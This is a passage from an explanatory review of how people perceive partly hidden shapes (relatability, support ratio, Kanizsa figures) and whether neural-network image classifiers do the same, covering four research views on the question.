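# Human visual completion and neural-network perception compared

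## How people complete a hidden shape, and how a network recognises one

Visual completion is the perception of whole objects from images that show only parts of them. Most objects in an ordinary scene are partly hidden behind something else, so people do this constantly and seldom notice. Psychologists have studied the process for over half a century. More recently, researchers have shown the same kinds of picture to artificial neural networks, the programs now used for image recognition, to find out whether a network that correctly names a half-hidden object also works out the shape of the hidden half or only recognises the visible half.

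When a cloth too small for a rectangular table covers the middle of the top and hangs over all four sides, only the corners show. A viewer sees the cloth and four wooden triangles, each bounded partly by short stretches of the table's edge. But the viewer also perceives a single rectangular top whose edges run straight from one corner to the next. The middle of each edge is missing from the image, and the visual system infers it from how the visible stretches line up.

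Anything beyond that is guesswork. The covered wood may have a stain, a hole or a folding leaf, and a viewer who says it doesn't is relying on what tables are usually like. It is hard for an observer to tell inference from guesswork, because both can lead the viewer to give the same answer ("it's a table"). Some of the experiments below separate them by asking people exactly where the hidden edge runs, which is a harder question than what the object is.

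### The Kanizsa triangle and the terms it illustrates

Seeing the table continue under the cloth is an example of amodal completion, which means perceiving an object as continuing behind whatever covers it (the occluder) without seeing the covered part. Observers perceive that the hidden part is there, but not what it looks like. Kellman, Yin and Shipley (1998) illustrate this by asking whether a completed surface has a small blue spot on it. Observers can answer when the completed surface lies in front of other things, but nobody can answer for wood under a cloth.

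The standard example of completion in front is the Kanizsa triangle, which the Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa made famous. It consists of three black discs on white paper, each with a wedge missing, and the three gaps face one another. People see a white triangle lying on top of three whole discs. The triangle has crisp sides and usually looks a little brighter than the paper around it, although the paper is equally white throughout. Each of those sides is, for most of its length, an illusory contour, an edge that people see where the image has no change of brightness or colour. The notched discs are inducers: visible fragments whose edges prompt a completion. The figure in fact contains both phenomena, because the discs complete amodally behind the triangle. (A square version uses four discs.)

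Illusory edges often correspond to real boundaries, as Hadad, Maurer and Lewis (2010) point out in *The development of contour interpolation*. When a bird with dark edges is against a dark background, parts of its outline are missing from the image, and a viewer who fills them in correctly perceives the bird's boundary.

Contour integration is the related ability to join separate, aligned fragments into one continuous outline. The usual test shows short edge segments scattered over a screen at random orientations, with a few among them that lie along a common curve. *Optimality of Human Contour Integration* (Ernst, Mandon and colleagues, 2012) compared observers' answers when looking for such curves with those of ideal detection models for the same pictures. A curve can be easy to spot while the gaps between its segments still look empty, so a person or a network may group fragments without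 filling in the gaps.

Figure-ground assignment means deciding which side of an edge belongs to the object and which side is background that continues behind it. A single edge doesn't settle this. When the model in *Predicting Illusory Contours Without Extracting Special Image Features* processed a picture of one black region next to one white region, it found two interpretations of equal cost, a black object on white and a white object on black. In the Kanizsa triangle, a disc has a bite out of it if the straight edges of the notch belong to the disc, but is whole and lies behind a triangle if they belong to the triangle. On the table, the line where wood meets cloth must likewise belong to the cloth, or the viewer would see four wooden triangles arranged around a piece of fabric.

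### The geometry of a join

The oldest rule for hidden edges is good continuation. In the early twentieth century, the Gestalt psychologists observed that people follow a line through a crossing along its smoothest course. Later researchers applied this rule to covered objects. According to Van Lier (1999), Kanizsa gave good continuation the main role in amodal completion and located it at T-junctions, where one contour runs into another and stops. Where a table edge disappears under the hem of the cloth, the hem is the bar of the T and the table edge is its stem. Van Lier also reports an explanation that Irvin Rock offered in 1983. If the wood really ended at each of the table's eight T-junctions, all eight ends would have to coincide with the hem by accident, and the visual system avoids interpretations that require such coincidences.

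"Smoothest course" is vague, though, and gives no rule for when two edges are too badly placed to join. In 1991, Philip Kellman and Thomas Shipley supplied a definite condition, which they named relatability. Kellman, Garrigan and Palmer (2010) explain how it works in *3D and Spatiotemporal Interpolation in Object and Surface Formation*.

Visual completion starts at tangent discontinuities, which are points where a contour has no single direction, such as corners and junctions. The optics of projection guarantee that an image contains some of these points whenever one object partly covers another, so they are good places to look for hidden edges. Experiments support this, since rounding off the sharp corners of the inducers in an illusory figure weakens the contours people see. But a discontinuity alone is not enough for completion, because the corners of a table are also discontinuities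 and its edges end there.

Completion depends on the relation between two visible edges that each end in such a point. The edges are relatable if they can be connected by a smooth curve that bends in only one direction and turns no more than 90 degrees in total. Fulvio and Singh (2006) give a version that is easier to apply by eye. When both edges are extended in straight lines, the extensions must meet and form an obtuse interior angle.

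The formal version goes as follows. At the end of each visible edge, draw a perpendicular, and extend the two perpendiculars until they cross. Let *R* be the longer one, *r* the shorter one, and θ the angle between them. The edges are relatable if and only if

0 ≤ *R* cos θ ≤ *r*

The left-hand side imposes the 90-degree limit, since the cosine is negative for larger angles. The right-hand side excludes edges so misaligned that a curve connecting them would have to bend one way and then the other.

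Perpendiculars to two parallel edges never cross, which makes this form awkward for a straight-sided table. Kellman and colleagues give an equivalent one. Put the end of the first edge at the point (0, 0), heading along the horizontal axis, and let the second edge begin at (*x*, *y*) with orientation θ. The two are relatable if

arctan(*y*/*x*) ≤ θ ≤ 90°

Suppose the front edge of the table is 100 cm long, with 15 cm visible at each end and 70 cm under the cloth. The left part disappears at (0, 0) and the right part emerges at (70, 0), parallel to it. Both arctan(0/70) and θ are zero, so the condition holds, and the viewer perceives one straight edge.

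If the two corners instead belong to different tables, and the right-hand table stands 10 cm further back, its edge emerges at (70, 10), still parallel to the first. Now arctan(10/70) is about 8 degrees and θ is still zero, so the condition fails. Any smooth connection would have to be S-shaped, and the two corners no longer look like parts of one edge. If the right-hand table were also turned by 20 degrees in the direction of the offset, the condition would hold again (8 ≤ 20 ≤ 90), and the corners should look like parts of a single, gently bowed edge.

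Taken strictly, the inequality rules out any offset between parallel edges, even a millimetre, but people are less exact. *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether two partly covered line segments belonged to the same line, with the segments shown at varying distances from the centre of gaze. Participants took account of how uncertain their own view was, though slightly less well than the best possible observer would have. The boundary between joined and unjoined edges is therefore somewhat gradual, and how gradual it is depends on viewing conditions.

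Relatability determines which joins are possible, and there is often more than one. On the table, the left-hand stretch of the front edge could also connect to the far stretch of the right-hand side, by a curve of exactly 90 degrees that would cut off a corner, but nobody sees this join. In the account that Kellman and his collaborators favour, vision forms all the geometrically permitted joins at an intermediate stage, and these then compete to appear in the final scene. Straight joins are stronger than sharply bent ones, so people see the straight front edge. Carrigan, Palmer and Kellman (2016), in *Differentiating Global and Local Contour Completion Using a Dot Localization Paradigm*, acknowledge that subjective reports and priming experiments find weak effects somewhat beyond the 90-degree limit, though tests that measure performance on a task generally don't.

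Colour also contributes, through what Kellman and colleagues treat as a separate process of surface interpolation, which connects patches of similar lightness, colour or texture. They demonstrate the two processes with three fragments behind a grey bar. The fragments look somewhat like one object if their edges align but their colours differ, or if they share a colour but their edges are out of line. If neither the colours nor the edges match, people see three objects. Four walnut corners with aligned edges therefore have both cues for being seen as one object.

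Tse (1999), in *Complete mergeability and amodal completion*, argued that relatability is neither necessary nor sufficient for completion. A later experiment, reported in *Perceptual Grouping of Closed Contours Is Disrupted by the Interpretation of the Scene Layout*, supports at least the claim that it is not sufficient. Contours that satisfied the three-dimensional version of relatability looked like the outline of a single object when they lay behind a mosaic bar, but observers did not complete contours with the same geometry when they lay in front of it. Relatability still works well as a first approximation for flat pictures, and it is useful for testing networks because an experimenter can switch it on and off by moving one fragment.

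Researchers disagree about whether the same process completes covered objects and illusory figures, which affects how much a test with Kanizsa figures can show about a table partly covered by a cloth. Shipley and Kellman (1992) asked some observers how strongly the parts of a covered object seemed to belong together, and others how clear the edges of a matching illusory figure looked. The two sets of ratings were almost perfectly correlated across many arrangements, including randomly generated ones, and they concluded that one process produces both kinds of completion. Anderson, Singh and Fleming reject this. They argue that vision cannot form a unit separately from placing it in depth, and that the two cases have opposite depths, since the completed object is behind in one and in front in the other. A single process would be expected to produce high correlations between the ratings, but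 two processes that follow similar geometric rules could also produce them. Inferring from a network's response to a Kanizsa square whether it can handle occlusion therefore assumes the single-process view.

### How much of the edge has to show

Relatable edges vary in how vividly people complete them. The best single predictor is the support ratio, the share of a completed edge's length that is physically visible. In a Kanizsa square with sides of length *l* and discs of radius *r*, each side has a real edge of length *r* at both ends, so the ratio is 2*r*/*l*. For the front of the table it is (15 + 15)/100, or 0.30. If the table is 60 cm deep, its shorter sides have a ratio of 30/60, or 0.50, so the same four corners should give a firmer impression of the short sides than of the long ones.

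In another 1992 paper, Shipley and Kellman varied disc size, spacing and overall size separately. According to Hadad and colleagues, larger discs and smaller gaps made the contours clearer, while enlarging the whole figure made no difference. This is useful when a viewer moves. Stepping back to twice the distance halves the images of both the visible wood and the whole side, so their ratio stays at 0.30. If completion depended on the size of the gap in the eye, the table would look whole from some distances and like separate pieces from others.

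Banton and Levi (1992), in *The perceived strength of illusory contours*, measured the strength of illusory edges directly. Observers looked at an illusory rectangle on one screen and adjusted the contrast of a real line on another until the two seemed equally visible. As the gap between the discs widened, the matching contrast fell. The four observers differed by a factor of about five, even after a correction for how well each could detect a faint line. Larger discs strengthened the contour, but only when it was longer than about half a degree of visual angle, and this finding rests on a single observer (Banton, judging by the initials). For that observer, making the rectangle taller barely changed the strength of its horizontal edges, which weakly suggests that an edge's strength depends on what lies along it and not on the figure as a whole.

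Hadad and colleagues used a test that is hard to pass without completing the edge. They rotated the four discs of a Kanizsa square slightly, so that its illusory sides bulged outward or curved inward, and asked people whether the shape was fat or skinny. They measured the smallest rotation at which a person answered correctly about 79 per cent of the time. Two versions of the test had support ratios of roughly 0.50 and 0.30, the same values as the short and long sides of the table. A third version, used as a baseline, had the curved sides drawn in.

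The participants were 6-, 9- and 12-year-olds and adults, with twenty people in each group. Children did as well as adults by age 9 when the sides were drawn in, but not until 12 when the sides were illusory. The 6-year-olds could do the task, but their sensitivity was the same at both support ratios, whereas older children and adults did better with more support. So the dependence on support ratio, which looks like a fixed law in adult data, emerges during middle childhood. Hadad and colleagues interpret this as interpolation becoming tuned to the contours most likely to be real. Maturation of the visual cortex would also explain why the changes happen at these ages, and the experiment cannot separate its effects from those of experience.

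This does not establish which visible parts matter most for *naming* an object, and a drawing with a high support ratio is not necessarily easy to name. Biederman (1987) investigated which parts matter in *Recognition-by-Components* by deleting corners from line drawings.

### When the edges and the symmetry disagree

In the account so far, a few visible edges near the gap determine the hidden shape. A rival idea, also with Gestalt roots, is that people complete an object in whatever way makes the whole as regular as possible. The two ideas agree for a rectangular table. To test which is right, experimenters draw a figure with, for example, a rounded lobe on each of three sides and cover the fourth side. Local continuation predicts a plain, smooth edge behind the cover, while global symmetry predicts a fourth lobe.

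Kanizsa devised some of the first conflicts of this type, and in his displays people see the local completion. In one, the regularity of the pattern implies that the cover hides the ends of two pentagons with a gap between them, but people see straight lines running across. But Carrigan and colleagues recount that an earlier priming study, which measured how a glimpse of a covered figure speeds up later judgements about complete ones, favoured the symmetrical completion. In 1995, Rob van Lier and colleagues found support for both the local and the symmetrical completion in drawing and matching tasks, and found that ambiguous figures primed both.

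Carrigan and colleagues proposed that both camps were right, but about different processes. One joins contours by local geometry and produces an edge with a definite position. The other, which they call recognition from partial information, uses symmetry or familiarity to suggest what the hidden object probably is, but produces no precise edge. In their example, a cat's head shows on one side of an occluder and its tail on the other. By relatability, the head joins up with a vase and the tail with a curved line. Observers still readily report a cat and believe its body is there, but they don't see where its back runs.

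If that is correct, asking people about location should distinguish the two. In the first experiment, a figure partly covered by a grey block appeared on a screen for 400 milliseconds. During the last 50 milliseconds, a red dot flashed on the block, and the participant said whether it lay inside or outside the hidden boundary. The program used the answers to move the dot and find two positions, one where the participant said "inside" about 71 per cent of the time and one where they said "outside" equally often. The distance between these positions measured how uncertain the participant was about where the boundary lay.

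Researchers told sixteen people to complete the figures locally and another sixteen to complete them symmetrically. Every participant first handled cardboard versions of the shapes, watched the cover come off, and drew the hidden edge correctly both before and after the test, so they all knew what was behind the block. The symmetry group was still far less exact. Its zone of uncertainty was wider by 22 minutes of arc for one figure and 29 for the other, or about 4 and 5 millimetres on the screen at the viewing distance of 60 cm. People in that group also disagreed more with one another about where the boundary was. For the first figure, their placements had a standard deviation of around 42 minutes of arc, compared with about 5 in the local group (taking square roots of the published variances).

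This is good evidence that the two kinds of completion differ in precision. It is weaker evidence about what people do spontaneously, because the instructions told each group which shape to complete. When the experimenters turn a covered figure into an illusory one with the same visible edges and gaps, no one sees the extra lobe. This also supports the two-process account, because if the lobe comes from guessing what lies behind a cover, it should disappear when there is no cover.

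For comparisons with machines, the most important distinction in the human literature is between recognising an object from partial information and completing its hidden shape. A network that outputs "cat" for a partly hidden cat has matched the first ability, but its answer does not show where the cat's back is.

### Why the rule suits the world

The geometry of relatability also describes edges in ordinary scenes. In 2001, Wilson Geisler and colleagues measured how often pairs of edge fragments occur together at each relative position and orientation in photographs of natural scenes. Kellman and colleagues report that these frequencies correlate highly with relatability, and that two fragments of the same physical contour are relatable far more often than not. People who join only relatable edges will therefore usually be right.

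Geisler and Perry (2009), in *Contour Statistics in Natural Images*, extended the approach to occlusion. They again measured the statistics of edge pairs, this time including whether both edges are lighter on the same side. They used these statistics to derive an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of them. They also gave people the same task, with stimuli taken from real photographs. Carrigan and colleagues count the results among the findings consistent with relatability.

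Perception could match scene statistics because evolution built the rule in or because each child learns it, and the slow development that Hadad and colleagues found is consistent with some of both. Either way, the match means that photographs contain the regularity. A network trained on enough of them therefore has the information it needs to learn the rule, though its training may not reward using that information.

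### How human completion goes wrong

People tend to complete a hidden shape in the way that is usually correct, so they get unusual shapes wrong. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed people what looked like a triangle with a strip across its middle. He then removed the strip to reveal that the two long sides crossed behind it, so the figure was not a triangle. When he put the strip back, people saw a plain triangle again, even though they now knew the true shape.

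The same thing can happen with furniture, because completion cannot detect an irregularity that leaves no trace in the visible part. If two small tables stand under one cloth, with their fronts in line and a gap between them, their outer corners satisfy relatability exactly as those of a single table do. The viewer will perceive one top, and may put a glass down where there is only cloth. Similarly, if someone saws a notch out of the middle of a single table's front edge, under the cloth, the visible parts of the edge don't change and people still perceive a straight edge.

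People may complete the right shape but place it slightly wrong. In the dot experiment, participants who completed locally put the boundary of one figure about 9 minutes of arc flatter than the geometry predicts, but made no reliable error with the other figure. In more complex arrangements, people also disagree about what is hidden. *A conceptual framework of computations in mid-level vision* describes a picture of overlapping grey and black shapes in which nearly everyone sees the grey one continue behind the black one, while only some also see the black one continue behind the grey. Completion extends to the picture's polka-dot background too, which seems to continue behind the shapes, dots included.

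When shapes of the same colour overlap, nothing in the image marks which one is in front. People tend to see the arrangement that keeps the illusory edges short, a preference known as Petter's rule. *Contour Completion and Relative Depth* reports an experiment in which both this preference and the support ratio had an effect. The preference doesn't depend on what the objects are, so people can see the wrong one in front.

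Human completion is therefore a demanding standard in some respects and a poor one in others. A network that fully reproduced it would locate hidden edges to within a few minutes of arc, but would also make the same error as people on Michotte's triangle. Human completion is also fast, with adults needing only about 40 milliseconds longer to perceive an illusory contour than a drawn one, according to earlier work by Guttman and Kellman that Hadad and colleagues cite.

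### What an image network learns, and how researchers test it

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and gives a score to each category on a list, such as table, cat or bicycle. It has many layers of simple arithmetic units between input and output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on the result, which is called the unit's activation.

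The weights are random at the start, so the scores are worthless. To train the network, a program shows it labelled photographs, often a million or more, and measures after each batch how far the scores are from the correct labels. The program then uses a standard calculation to find the small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After many passes through the collection, the network scores most of the photographs correctly. Researchers then test it on photographs kept out of training, and the percentage it gets right is its accuracy.

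Ordinary training on labelled photographs scores a network only on the labels it predicts. If some photographs show tables partly covered by cloths, the network could reduce its error by representing the hidden edge and recognising the resulting rectangle, or by learning that wooden corners next to fabric usually go with the label "table". Training rewards both strategies equally, and accuracy on held-out photographs does not show which one the network uses.

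Networks differ in how they combine information from distant parts of an image. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, layer after layer. A filter in the first layer may cover a square only three pixels wide. Units in later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to larger areas. Two table corners on opposite sides of a picture can therefore affect the same unit only after several layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 pixels square, and lets every patch use information from every other. It can relate two distant corners from its first layer, though training won't necessarily lead it to use that ability to join edges.

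A masked autoencoder is trained to reconstruct hidden patches of an image, often three quarters of them, from those that remain, without labels. This is closer to completion than classification is, because the training score depends on how accurately the network reconstructs the missing patches. The task differs from the case of the table because the missing patches are absent from the input and the network receives their positions. A cloth is a visible object with its own colour and edges, so a network given an image of a covered table has to distinguish the cloth's edges before it can continue the others.

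Vision-language models take in both images and text. Some learn from captioned pictures to score how well a sentence fits an image. A researcher can use such a model as a classifier by having it score "a photo of a table" against alternative descriptions. Other models answer in text, so a researcher can ask how many tables are in the picture or whether the front edge is straight.

Developers modify most networks after their first training, before putting them into use. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller, more specific collection, such as photographs of covered objects, which adjusts the network's weights. Success after fine-tuning on covered objects shows that the network can learn the task, but not whether it already had the ability.

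Researchers test what a network has already learned in one of two ways. Zero-shot testing uses the model without further training on the task. It shows what the model does by itself, but the model can fail for mundane reasons. It may never have been trained on black shapes on a white background, or it may misinterpret the question. Decoder-fit testing leaves the network's weights unchanged, records its internal activations for a set of test pictures, and fits a simple classifier (the decoder) to those activations. If the decoder can tell fat illusory squares from skinny ones in pictures it was not fitted on, the activations contain information that separates the two.

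The information a decoder finds may not be an illusory edge. The fat and skinny squares differ in the angles of their visible discs, and a decoder can use those angles directly. Careful studies therefore run the same decoder on the raw pixels or on an untrained network to see how much of its success comes from the pictures alone. The network also may not use the information the decoder finds. For example, a decoder could learn to separate tables with aligned corners from tables with shifted ones, using the activations of a network that labels every picture "table".

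## Four views on whether neural networks complete shapes

According to one strong claim about machine vision, neural networks lack the human ability to recover a whole object from a few cues, such as the four corners of a table. On this view, networks therefore cannot robustly tell an object from its background, and nobody should rely on them where a missed object could hurt someone.

This view combines three claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. The first is that networks do not represent the hidden part of an object. The second is that they confuse an object with whatever surrounds or covers it. The third is that these weaknesses cause dangerous errors in real use. Whether they do also depends on what a system has to detect and what other information it has. For example, a car may need to detect a pedestrian behind a parked van without needing to locate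 the pedestrian's hidden leg.

The "therefore" in the strong claim is also weaker than it looks. Completing the tabletop depends on assigning the hem to the cloth, so a system that completes the table as people do must already have separated the two. It doesn't follow that a system unable to complete the table is unable to separate it from the cloth, as the strong claim assumes. A network could label every pixel of visible wood "table" and every pixel of fabric "cloth" while containing no information about the edge between the corners. The inference is better when part of the boundary is missing from the image, as with the dark bird against a dark background, because a system then has to fill in the edge to find where the bird stops.

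"Lack" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the networks trained so far don't complete shapes, or that networks of a certain design can't, whatever images they are trained on. A test of one trained network can support the first claim but provides little evidence for the second, and much of the disagreement among researchers is about how far to generalise from such tests.

### Networks respond to local features and do not represent objects

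The most sceptical view is that a network recognises a table by detecting features that tables tend to have, such as wood grain and right-angled corners, without representing the table itself. Nicholas Baker, James Elder and Philip Kellman (co-author of the relatability condition) hold versions of this view, largely because of experiments on how networks respond to outlines and silhouettes.

Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) make the theoretical case. They use an existing distinction between "stuff", meaning textures and materials that a statistical summary describes well, and "things", meaning individual objects. A thing holds together physically, so pulling one part moves the rest. People also keep representing a thing when it sends no light to the eye, as when a ball rolls behind a box. Peters and Kriegeskorte call such a representation "untethered" because the current input no longer controls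 it.

Most image classifiers of the time were feedforward convolutional networks, in which signals pass once from input to output. According to Peters and Kriegeskorte, these networks stay tied to the input and represent it without dividing it into distinct objects. They pool local features across the image, which happens to be enough to distinguish most categories. If that is right, a network shown the covered table has no representation of an object that the hidden edge could belong to.

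*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this outcome. Evolution shaped human vision under many pressures and had to build on older visual systems, whereas engineers usually optimise a network for classification alone and start from a very different design. Human vision and a neural network could therefore both become accurate and have little else in common.

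Their review then lists more than a dozen differences between networks and people, several of them directly relevant to completion. When networks use shape at all, they tend to use local pieces of outline, and they are insensitive to how an object's parts are arranged. In one set of tests, networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, also did not represent depth or occlusion.

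Bowers and colleagues also explain why many researchers had concluded that networks see much as people do. Brain-Score, a public ranking, rates networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behavioural responses to a set of images. It averages over all the images, so a high rank doesn't show which image properties produced the agreement. A network could also predict these responses well without working like the brain, just as a digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock without sharing its mechanism. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments, in which a researcher changes one property of a picture and compares the results. Moving only one corner of the table out of line would be such an experiment.

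If the sceptical view is correct, networks should respond similarly whether or not fragments line up. Any success with a Kanizsa figure should disappear once the angles of the notches no longer reveal the answer, and larger networks trained on more photographs of the usual kind shouldn't do much better. Linsley and Serre (2023) go further in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, a reply to Bowers and colleagues. They report that the mismatch with human strategies is getting worse as networks grow.

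The case is strongest against the networks that were tested, mostly convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that the largest networks then available did better on degraded images, but say the networks' errors still differed from people's.

### Completion comes from enough suitable images

A more optimistic view is that these failures reflect gaps in training. Its proponents include Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), who tested people and networks on fragmented objects, and Been Kim and colleagues (2021), who examined whether networks show closure, the tendency to see a nearly closed outline as a single shape.

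They argue that because relatability matches the edges in photographs, a network that uses it will make fewer errors on partly covered objects. Training should therefore favour the use of relatability, provided that covered objects are common and simpler cues don't already reveal the label.

The training images have to be suitable as well as numerous because networks may rely on simpler cues when those are available. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes an experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues altered the textures in a training set so that only shape predicted the label. Networks that would otherwise have relied on texture then classified by shape. Firestone interprets this as showing that the networks had been capable of using shape, but their earlier training had not required it.

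Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, propose a similar remedy on a larger scale. They accept that networks miss much of what psychologists have discovered about vision, but they would keep deep learning and change the tasks so that networks have to understand scenes and prepare skilled actions, as animals do. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) also defend networks as models of human cognition, citing how much networks can represent and how easily researchers can extend them.

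Peters and Kriegeskorte concede part of the argument. Working out the best explanation of an image from scratch is slow, but a feedforward network can store the results of inferences it needs often and generalise from them to some extent, which is called amortised inference. Such a network might therefore learn to continue the edges of tables under cloths, because both are common. They doubt that it could do the same for unusual arrangements unless it were unrealistically large.

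Evidence also suggests that better images don't fix the problem permanently. Bowers and colleagues cite a study in which networks first learned to rely on shape, then had to learn new categories that differed in both shape and a simpler feature. The networks went back to using the simpler feature, while people given the same categories relied on shape.

If the learning view is right, networks should get steadily better at completing shapes as they train on more suitable images, largely regardless of their design, and networks of the same design should fail when they have seen too few. The view can be tested only if its defenders say in advance how many images are enough. Otherwise, they can attribute any failure to insufficient training.

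### Completion needs feedback or sideways connections

A recurrent network has connections that run sideways within a layer or back from later layers to earlier ones, so it can process the same picture over several steps, each using the results of the one before. The brain has connections of both kinds. The research groups of Gabriel Kreiman, Thomas Serre and Rufin VanRullen have built recurrent models to test whether completion depends on these connections.

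Peters and Kriegeskorte, who are also sympathetic to this view, argue that a feedforward network, which detects patterns with fixed filters, can't have a separate filter for every smooth closed outline. There are far too many outlines, and more still once other objects partly cover them. But the outlines all follow the short rule that each piece of edge continues smoothly from the one before, and sideways connections can apply that rule repeatedly. A unit that detects a horizontal edge increases the activity of the horizontal-edge units on either side of it, which do the same for their neighbours, so activity spreads into the gap in the edge.

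This might account for illusory contours. The covered table is harder to explain, because the cloth is visible where the hidden edge should go. Peters and Kriegeskorte suggest that a network would need separate units for inferred edges to represent the cloth and the edge behind it at the same place but different depths. Separate units would also help prevent the network from treating its own inferences as new evidence.

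Backward connections could produce completion by another route:

1. The visible corners activate a unit in a later layer that represents a table.
2. Connections from that unit predict what the earlier layers should detect if a table is present, including an unbroken front edge.
3. The middle of the edge is missing, which would normally count as evidence against a table.
4. The network also represents the cloth, which accounts for the gap, so the missing edge no longer counts against the table.

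Peters and Kriegeskorte point out that this would explain why people complete an object amodally when something covers part of it, but not when the same part is deleted. Human completion also takes time to emerge, which they see as a sign of repeated processing. Slagter (2023) wants a larger change, in which researchers model perception as an active process guided from the top down rather than one that mostly flows upward from the image.

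If these arguments are right, recurrent networks should do better than feedforward ones of similar size and training, especially on heavily covered objects, and their answers should improve over successive steps. But feedback can't be strictly necessary. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, note that anyone can convert a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps into a feedforward one by copying its layers once for each step. The defensible claim is that feedback lets a network complete shapes with fewer units or after fewer training images.

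Recurrence isn't sufficient either. Peters and Kriegeskorte say that object representations don't automatically emerge when a recurrent network learns a task, and that modellers have had to build in structure such as slots, which are groups of units each reserved for one object.

### Scores alone cannot decide

Firestone, like Funke and colleagues, focuses more on what would count as evidence that networks complete shapes than on whether they do. Two systems can get the same score by different processes. They can also have similar abilities but get different scores because the test handicaps one of them.

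Firestone takes the second possibility from linguistics and developmental psychology, which distinguish competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does on a given occasion). Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the dropping probably reflects poor control of their hands. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in competence. Because chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, but he still didn't acquire its grammar.

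Image classifiers are also handicapped by having to choose from a fixed list of labels. A classifier may call a pattern of stripes a crossword puzzle because no other label fits better. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the same labels, they agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can give a machine human limits, for example by filtering its input through a model of the retina. They can give people a machine's limits, such as a fixed list of labels. Or they can adapt the task to each. In a completion test, they might first find which fragments of a table are most useful to people and which are most useful to the network, then compare how well each performs when some of those fragments are missing.

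Funke and colleagues offer five checks, which apply to completion as follows.

1. Isolate the property in question. If a recurrent network that has also seen more images does better on covered tables, either difference could be the cause.
2. Align the conditions. People bring a lifetime of visual experience to a test and may see each picture only briefly, and a feedforward network has no direct equivalent of a brief look.
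3. Distinguish necessary from sufficient mechanisms. A model with feedback that completes a square shows that feedback can do the job. Something else might do it too.
4. Test whether the result generalises. Funke and colleagues trained a network to separate closed outlines from open ones, which it did almost perfectly, but it fell to near chance when they changed the colour or width of the lines.
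5. Resist human bias. The researchers had assumed that this task required contour integration, since people are thought to solve it that way. A second network that could use only small patches of the picture still did well, apparently by looking for the loose end of a short line.

The first network probably used a cue other than loose ends, because it still succeeded on pictures where short extra lines made loose ends uninformative. Its accuracy did not show that it integrated contours, or which shortcut it used.

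Removing the unfair features of a test is hard, because the result can depend on both the network and the pictures used. Firestone's example of a difference between people and networks that survives all his precautions is judging whether two shapes are the same. A 2018 study from Serre's group found that feedforward networks did little better than chance at this task. The group took this as a sign that feedback mechanisms are important. Funke and colleagues then used a larger feedforward network, pretrained on ImageNet, and it learned the task from far fewer examples. Bowers and colleagues objected that the test pictures closely resembled the training pictures, and reported that networks failed on many unfamiliar kinds of shape.

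In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) adds that critics often compare machines with an idealised human, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. With Michotte's figure, for example, a test that credits only the human answer would penalise a network for not seeing a triangle, even though the figure doesn't contain one.

This position predicts that whether a given network appears to complete shapes will often depend on the controls researchers use, but not what the result will be. People can use this position to excuse machines' failures indefinitely. Firestone's own safeguard is that once a fair range of accommodations has failed to close a gap between humans and machines, researchers should accept the difference, at least provisionally.

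### Where the views agree and where they conflict

These views are largely compatible. Networks trained on ordinary labelled photographs might rely on local features, training on more suitable images might make them rely on shape, and feedback might reduce the number of images they need. Few of the researchers hold just one view. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe what feedforward networks lack and suggest recurrence as part of the solution. Serre's group builds recurrent models, but Linsley and Serre also call for better training data and learning algorithms.

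The views disagree mainly about which differences between human and network perception remain after good training. Bowers and colleagues expect differences due to design to persist. Proponents of learning expect most of these to disappear, even in a plain feedforward network. Proponents of feedback expect such a network to keep failing on heavily covered or unfamiliar objects unless it is impractically large. Five questions separate these positions. Some of the predictions in the table are explicit in the literature, and others are implied by the reasoning behind each view.

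| Question | Local features | Learning | Feedback | Fair tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which fragments carry a shape? | Networks use distinctive local details, even when the parts are out of place | Networks come to use the same fragments as people as training improves | Feedback helps most when the fragments are far apart | Different useful fragments need not mean a different process |
| Do networks fill in missing edges? | No; they succeed by using the visible fragments directly | Yes, after enough suitable training | Yes, if they are recurrent, and over several steps | Unknown until controls rule out the use of fragments alone |
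| Where does the ability come from? | From mechanisms for objects and parts that current designs lack | From the images, with design mattering little | From the connections, when training is equal | Possibly from more than one source |
| Does equal accuracy mean equal perception? | No; errors remain unlike people's | Increasingly, as training comes to resemble human experience | Only if the networks also process images recurrently | Not by itself, and unequal accuracy doesn't prove the opposite |
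| Do networks separate objects from their surroundings? | Poorly; familiar objects in odd places cause errors | Yes, once training stops pairing objects with their usual settings | Better with feedback, especially in clutter | It depends on whether people face the same pictures and limits |

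## Whether corners or sides carry the shape

The cloth in the table example leaves all four corners in view. Suppose someone replaces it with a napkin over each corner, so that only the middle of each side shows. The total length of visible edge may be the same, but the viewer now sees four separate straight lines instead of four right angles. An observer who relies on corners should have more trouble with the napkins, and one who relies on straight edges should have more trouble with the cloth. Comparing the two cases is a simple way to test whether people and networks use the same parts of an outline.

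Researchers have reported that people depend more on corners and networks more on sides. The claim about people holds for some drawings, mostly when people see them very briefly. The claim about networks comes from tests of only four designs, and the researchers did not show people the same pictures.

### Why corners might matter more

Biederman's theory of recognition by components holds that people recognise an object by working out which simple solids make it up and how they fit together. His set of 36 solids, which he calls geons, includes bricks, cylinders, cones and wedges. He compares them to the sounds of speech, since about 44 phonemes are enough for every word in English. The same parts can make different objects depending on their arrangement, so a curved arc on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, while the same arc across the top makes a pail.

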